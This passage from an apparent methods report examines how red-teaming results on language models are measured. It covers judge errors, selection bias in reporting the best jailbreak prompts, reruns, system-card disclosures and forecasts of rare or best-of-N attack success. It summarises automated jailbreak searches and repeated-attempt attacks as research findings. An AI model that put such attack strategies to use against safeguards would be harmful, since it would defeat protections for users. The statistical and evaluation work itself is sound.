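This works well for common failures, but for rare ones it requires an extremely precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 1% would explain every flag without any harmful outputs. To estimate that rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless outputs, and the margin of error would still be as large as the true failure rate. Validation sets are usually far smaller. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 279 outputs and found that the judge wrongly flagged 15 of the 157 harmless ones. On a system that fails 0.1% of the time, this judge would flag about 10% of outputs.

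Checking the flagged outputs takes much less work. If people read 200 of the 1,089 flagged outputs in the example, they would find about 17 harmful ones. They could then estimate that the harmful outputs the judge catches make up roughly 0.05% to 0.15% of all outputs. To estimate how many it misses, they would also need to read a random sample of unflagged outputs.

Tuning the judge on human labels creates another selection problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, describes a judge that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. An auditor who keeps revising a judge's instructions therefore needs to test the final version on human labels that weren't used in the revisions.

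A second round of automated judging can also expose mistakes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models with four families of automated attack and up to 7,826 harmful requests. A scoring model guided each search. Five models from five companies then judged every output the scoring model had flagged, and Franco counted an output as a failure only if at least four agreed.

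On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 54.4% of the flagged outputs from one attack family and 15.5% from another. The published counts imply that the scoring model alone would have given success rates of about 16% and 49%. After the panel's review, the rates were 8.5% and 7.7%, so the second family no longer had an advantage, though it had seemed three times as effective. The comparison is approximate because the second family covered only some of the requests.

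The number of judges who must agree also matters. The next table covers the two attack families that Franco used on all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 4.45% | 10.39% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 3.53% | 8.68% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
| All five | 0.82% | 1.37% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 changes between rows. An auditor who chose the rule after seeing the results could make either of those two look worse than the other.

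A panel can't recover failures that the scoring model missed, because it sees only the flagged outputs. Franco therefore calls the rates lower bounds, though that holds only if the panel makes few false alarms. *REPRO* (2026), which reports success rates of 100%, describes the same problem in its own re-scoring, where other rubrics were applied only to the attacks that the original judge had accepted, "a set selected by the quantity under test".

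The judges may also share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on wrong verdicts. When all the others misjudged an output, the remaining judge did far worse than usual, with one judge's accuracy falling from 54% to 17%. Human review is the better check for a serious finding, provided the reviewers read whole outputs. In a small sample, Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed outputs began like refusals or warnings but then supplied what was requested.

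### When the maximum is the right target

Many red teams don't need to estimate a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude from their criticism any red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common it is. One example that a person has verified is enough to show that a failure can happen, however many prompts the program tried, as with the leaflet assistant's dose errors.

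There is also a good argument for counting the best of many attempts. A real attacker can send hundreds of prompts and needs only one to work, so an average over all prompts would understate the danger. If an attacker can make 392 attempts, the developer should want to know the chance that at least one succeeds.

Selection is then part of what is being measured, so much of the bias disappears. Suppose the 200 identical conditions from the earlier example were prompts, each with a 2% chance of a harmful reply and run 50 times. Someone who makes all 10,000 attempts will almost certainly get a harmful reply, and it is accurate to report that. But the prompt with the most successes will again appear to work about 9% of the time, and an attacker who copies it will succeed only 2% of the time. The winner's curse therefore still affects the estimated rate of any single prompt, even when the maximum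 is the right measure for the whole attack.

The bias can also affect the success rate of the attack as a whole. If a program starts afresh on every goal, its success rate is an ordinary average over goals and should be about the same on new ones. This no longer holds if the auditor tries many wordings on a set of goals and reports the success rate of the wording that worked on the most goals. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this figure from the wording's success rate on new goals, which is the fairer measure of a "universal" attack. Choosing the strongest of several attack methods by their scores on the same goals causes the same bias.

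The maximum is too low in another respect, because it reflects only what that program found within its budget. A more skilled attacker might find something worse, and a low success rate after 392 attempts is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve with a million.

When harm doesn't require an attacker, the number of patients harmed depends on the average failure rate and the number of questions, so the worst case is the wrong measure. A patient who asks the leaflet assistant about a dose doesn't send 392 versions of the question and act on the most dangerous answer. Estimating the number of patients harmed from a small test raises the separate problem of forecasting from small samples.

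### Running each attack again

A prompt that succeeds once might work 1% of the time or 90% of the time. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025), Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues therefore propose running each attack many times to calculate its success rate. They generated 384 attacks on an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran each 50 times. Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, while a smaller group worked considerably more often.

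Rerunning the successful prompts can separate the strong ones from the lucky ones. Suppose a program writes 1,000 weak prompts that each succeed 1% of the time and 10 strong prompts that each succeed half the time. Running every prompt once gives about 15 successes, ten of them from weak prompts. If the auditor runs those 15 prompts another 50 times each, the strong ones will each succeed about 25 times and the weak ones almost never more than three times. This takes only 750 extra runs. The auditor has to leave out each prompt's first run, since the prompt was selected because that run succeeded.

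Even with fifty runs, the measured rate of a prompt that works 10% of the time has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The highest of 384 such rates will therefore tend to overstate that prompt's true rate, which needs to be estimated again from another set of runs. Fifty runs are also too few to find rare failures reliably, since a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 61% chance of never working in that many runs. Freenor and colleagues warn that the cost of repetition may be prohibitive in some settings.

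Reruns can't reveal a judge's systematic errors. Freenor and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the attacks, respond to them and judge the responses, so any systematic error in its judgements would recur in all 50 runs. The results also apply only to the exact wording of each prompt, so supporting a claim about similar prompts would still require testing new ones.

### What reports in 2026 disclose

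A reader can interpret a red-teaming result much better if they know how much searching produced it, how the testers chose which failures to report, and whether those failures happened again. Three reports from 2026 provide different parts of this information.

| Report | Amount of searching | Choice of attacks or failures | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco | Number of attempts for each attack family and model, with the search settings | Outputs that the scoring model flagged and four of five judges confirmed | Judges reviewed the outputs again, but Franco describes no reruns of the prompts |
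| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Number of attempts allowed in some tests | Prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and attacks curated by an outside company | OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on the new model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search | Attacks derived from internal red teaming | OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks and retests them after a fix |

Franco gives the most complete account of the amount of searching and of the judges. For some attack families, an "attempt" in Franco's tables can be a whole search with several prompts, so the success rates for those families reflect the best result from several tries. Franco also discloses that a newer attacking model ran the tests on Fable 5.1, so some of Fable 5.1's higher rate could come from a stronger attacker. The example failures come from Opus 4.8's most exposed and most serious categories, so they show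 what can go wrong but are not typical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, states how it combines results from repeated attempts. In one test, attackers adapt to the model over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. In another, the company Gray Swan used 1,810 curated attacks hidden in web pages and other outside content. It estimated that the success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% could mean that every kind of attack works 0.6% of the time or that 8.5% of them always work. The card also reports results for 1 and 10 attempts, which help distinguish these cases, but it doesn't explain how Gray Swan chose the 1,810 attacks.

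The choice of attacks matters even more in the card's test with a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI had instructed attacking models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so, as it notes, those models' lower scores are expected. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 5% of all possible prompts, but on unrelated ones. If the test uses only prompts that defeat the old model, the old model fails every time and the new one only 5% of the time, although neither is safer. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data. This guards against Astra having merely learned the attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias in favour of newer models. Attackers that adapt to each model provide a fairer comparison.

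OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives its search effort in computing time, which shows that the search was large but not how many prompts or goals it covered. Reproducing a jailbreak before fixing it shows that the first success was not a fluke. But the card gives no success rate for individual jailbreaks, so a reader can't tell a prompt that works once in a hundred attempts from one that nearly always works. OpenAI also warns that at high budgets both the grader and the model have to withstand every attack, and it expects results at those budgets to vary more.

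Even the choice of test items can raise a failure rate. For the GPT-5.2 system card of December 2025, OpenAI removed items that all of its models had consistently handled safely, because those items no longer distinguished between models. If this kind of filtering removed 800 of 1,000 items, the failure rate on the remaining 200 would be five times the original rate. OpenAI also traced some of one model's apparent failures in this test to the grader.

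News coverage can leave out even more context. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* described an AI agent that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, covering 68 goals. The article gives a success rate of 85% but doesn't make clear whether this is a share of attacks or of goals. It does disclose that the same model wrote the attacks and judged the results, and it advises security teams to identify which findings are scoring errors.

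The GPT-5.6 card also includes a measurement that did not involve searching for failures. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. Random sampling avoids the bias that comes from searching for bad prompts, but at such low rates even rare grading errors can distort the estimate. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, that alone would produce 10 flags per 100,000. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and relies mainly on comparisons between models, where equal grading errors would largely cancel out. It tested each category for a change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could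 appear to have changed by chance.

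## Do the statistical tools made for extremes carry over to AI failures?

OpenAI could estimate its rate of harassment violations because a random sample contained enough of them to count. An auditor looking for a failure that occurs once in ten million replies will probably see no cases in such a sample and has to extrapolate. Dam engineers do the same when they estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river records. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the highest values on record and extends it. Russell and colleagues built their ozone method on this theory, but ozone readings suit it in ways that AI failures often don't.

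### What the ozone method needs

Ozone is measured on a continuous scale, so we can tell which of two extreme days was worse. The method can take a yes/no input, such as whether it rained, but not a yes/no outcome. Suppose an auditor puts the leaflet assistant's results on the ozone study's scale. The 49 failures among 4,000 answers all tie, and ranking them at the middle of their group puts each at a 1-in-160 level. If a failure occurs on an input whose index is at a 1-in-1,000 level, the method scores this as a poor match, no better than an index at a 1-in-26 level. It penalises the index for being too extreme, although nobody measured how bad the failure was. Failure rates and tests based on counts are better suited to yes/no outcomes.

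Some AI failures can be measured, as in driving simulators. The leaflet auditor can divide the dose in each answer by the correct dose. But these ratios may cluster at 10 and 1,000, where the assistant has misplaced a decimal point or confused milligrams with micrograms. These mistakes may have different causes from rounding errors of 5%, and if so, a curve fitted to the small errors is of little use for predicting the large ones.

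The method also needs many comparable cases. It used the top 5% of days, about 200 in Atlanta. The top 5% of the leaflet answers would contain all 49 extreme failures, but also about 150 answers that were less bad or correct.

Finally, the process has to be stable, or change in a way the analyst can correct for. Ozone levels fell during the study, so the team judged each day against others in the same four-year block. Judging each version of an assistant only against its own answers would hide progress. If tenfold dose errors fell from 1 answer in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the worst 1% of answers from each version would still count as equally extreme. An auditor can avoid the problem by testing one fixed version, an option weather researchers don't have. But a company that hosts the model or the judge may update it without notice.

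### Where to draw the severity line

A model used as a judge usually gives one of a few severity levels instead of a measurement. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted an output as harmful at 0.75 or above. Such a scale allows only a few possible thresholds. It also can't be used to extrapolate to worse failures, because an output far worse than any seen before would still score 1.

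An auditor who sets the failure line after seeing the scores can choose the line that makes a condition look worst, which adds another search. In the earlier fresh test, 2% of answers elsewhere fail, and a condition passes if at least 6 of 100 fresh inputs fail. A harmless condition passes 1.5% of the time. The auditor could also try a milder line that 5% of answers elsewhere cross, requiring 11 failures, and a stricter one that 1% cross, requiring 4. A harmless condition would pass each test alone 1% to 2% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the three 3.5% of the time. The increase would be larger if the tests did not share many of the same failures.

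An auditor who has already looked at several lines can account for this in the null runs. The auditor shuffles the severity scores instead of the pass-or-fail labels, then picks the worst combination of condition and line in each run.

Checking other lines afterwards is still useful, as long as the auditor reports all of them. If leaflets with two or more tables do worse for errors of at least twofold, fivefold and tenfold, the finding doesn't depend on the choice of ten. If the difference disappears when the line moves from ten to eight or twelve, the finding probably rests on a few answers close to the line. Agreement between lines is not independent confirmation, since every tenfold error also counts as an error of at least twofold. Some conditions may matter only for the worst failures, as the ozone team suspected was true of rain, so disagreement between distant lines doesn't refute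 a finding.

### Common among failures, or likely to fail?

Two figures can link a condition to failures: the share of failures that meet the condition, and the failure rate among cases that meet it. The table adds an invented second condition to the leaflet example.

| Condition | Share of all questions | Share of all failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more tables | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 9 of 49 (18%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
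| More than two pages | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) | 34 of 49 (69%) | 34 of 2,400 (1.4%) |

Most failures involve long leaflets, mainly because most questions do. The failure rate for long leaflets is barely above the overall rate of 1.2%. Leaflets with several tables account for fewer than a fifth of the failures, but questions about them are more than ten times as likely to lead to a failure.

The ozone study's question is closer to the third column, while a risk report usually needs the figure in the last. For the ozone data, the two figures can be equal because the weather index and ozone are on a common scale. If 200 days exceed the weather index threshold, 200 exceed the ozone threshold, and 60 exceed both, the share is 30% in either direction. The number of cases that meet a condition such as "two or more tables" can differ from the number of failures, so the two shares can be far apart.

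One can convert between them:

failure rate = overall failure rate × (share of failures / share of questions)

For the tables, this is 1.2% × (18.4/1.5), or 15%. A file of incident reports or successful attacks gives only the share of failures in which the condition was present. To get the failure rate under that condition, the auditor also needs to know how often the system fails overall and how common the condition is in use.

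### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get around the yes/no problem by giving each query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both pass a test might have probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and this difference helps to forecast what will happen with many more queries.

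The method converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and ranks the queries by it. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls along a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. The score that one query in n should exceed is then

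ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

which they convert back into a probability. (The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed.)

Suppose the line gives a probability of 0.001 (10⁻³) for the 1-in-100 query and 0.01 (10⁻²) for the 1-in-1,000 query. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2. Because the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to −1.33 and then −0.89, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 13%.

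To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would reply to a query with one particular sentence containing the answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

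The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% were off by more than three on average. A developer who wants assurance that no query will reach a dangerous probability would therefore need a wide safety margin.

The risk also depends on more than the worst query. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply, no single query looks alarming, but about ten replies will be harmful. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, using the same fitted line for the rarest queries.

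### Tests on newer models

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They calculated the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

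They trace such errors to three sources. Chance variation in which prompts are in the test set tends to make the forecast too high. A tail that curves instead of following a straight line can make it too high or too low. A kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use makes it too low. Suppose 1 leaflet question in 1,000 concerns a drug measured in micrograms. A test of 200 questions has an 82% chance of including none, while 100,000 questions from patients will include about 100. A line fitted to the other questions cannot predict how the assistant will handle the microgram questions.

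A fixed correction would not help, because the direction of the error can change with the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum used tests of different sizes to forecast the worst result among ten times as many prompts. For the smallest Qwen3 model, on a larger set of flagged prompts, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and clearly too high from 25,000.

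Their own solution is to train the model until its highest scores lie closer to a line. A version of this training designed to change the model very little reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. They warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so an auditor would have to check the trained model in other ways.

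### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker can also send the same harmful request repeatedly. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Their judge flagged the model's most likely reply for 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 random replies to each question, the judge flagged at least one reply for 74% of them. With so many replies, a judge that wrongly flags only 1 harmless reply in 10,000 could produce most of that rise.

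Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast this kind of growth from fewer attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θ, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A request resists N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

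attack success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so the success rate rises slowly.

The version that worked best starts from the measured rate after n attempts:

forecast for N attempts = 1 − (1 − rate after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, ten times as many attempts will halve the remaining 40%, so the forecast success rate for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

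Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler calculation was off by 12.04 points, largely because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's average forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The Beta distribution passed the team's test of fit in nine combinations, and the largest forecast error, 6 points, came from a combination where the fit was marginal.

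The forecasts were impressively accurate, but the task was easier than forecasting rare failures. They covered only a tenfold increase in attempts, and the attacks eventually succeeded on 72% to 100% of requests. The team left out the most expensive frontier models to limit costs. SABER also requires yes/no verdicts, and its basic formula implies that every request eventually succeeds. An extension allows for requests that never succeed, but 100 failed attempts can't show whether a request never succeeds or succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

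### Noise in the ten highest scores

The method of Jones and colleagues uses only the ten highest scores, which makes it vulnerable to the winner's curse. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the auditor estimates each from 100 replies. The highest estimate will average about 5.5%, and the top ten will almost always all be 4% or higher. In a typical result, where three queries score 5% and seven score 4%, the fitted line gives a forecast of about 10.5% for the worst of 100,000 queries, although all of them have a true probability of 1%. With 10,000 replies per query, the highest estimate would be only about 1.3%.

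In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of a chosen sentence directly from the model's output probabilities. The scores then contain no sampling noise, so the probability stated for the highest-scoring query is accurate, though chance still affects which queries are in the test. This measurement is narrower, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other sentences.

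The team also ran a smaller test, sampling 100 to 500 replies per query and counting those that contained a key word. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. But the "true" worst cases were also the highest of many noisy estimates, so the comparison could have hidden much of the inflation. An auditor can reduce this inflation by rerunning the queries with the highest estimates and counting only the new replies, as with successful red-teaming prompts.

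Rare failures take many sampled replies to measure, so researchers are looking for more efficient estimates. Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, which they used to forecast the worst case among unseen queries from the same set. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sampled only from the original model, but devoted more of the sampling to partly written replies that seemed to be heading towards a failure.

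Both methods need access to the model's internal workings, and such estimates can be biased. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that distortions in one existing estimator based on the model's internal activations mainly lead to overestimates for rare events.

### Which queries can support a forecast?

A forecast for "1 query in 100,000" has a clear meaning only if the queries are random draws from a distribution the auditor can specify. Queries written by a model can meet this requirement. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, the model wrote every query for a given question from the same fixed instruction, without seeing the results of earlier queries. The 90,000 later queries therefore came from the same source as the first 1,000.

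Prompts that a search has optimised are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The second-best prompt may be a lightly edited copy of the best, and scores rise as the search uses earlier results to choose new prompts. One can still draw a line through the ten highest scores, but extending it to 100,000 can't predict what would happen over 100,000 questions from users, who don't write prompts this way, or over 100,000 more rounds of the search, which may improve or get stuck. Jones and colleagues add that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to come up in use and miss others that do come up.

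If an auditor stops the search and freezes the program that writes the prompts, the program's new prompts are random draws again. A forecast based on them applies to an attacker who uses the frozen program, but not to patients asking about their medicine.

Even random samples can mislead if they come from the wrong distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the number of queries is large enough. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge, and may change if any of these changes.

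For the leaflet assistant, the auditor could randomly sample new user questions about leaflets with two or more tables and estimate the probability that each leads to a tenfold dose error. The average of these probabilities is the condition's failure rate, and calculating it requires no extreme value theory. The fitted line would be useful only for further estimates, such as how dangerous the worst of a million such questions might be.
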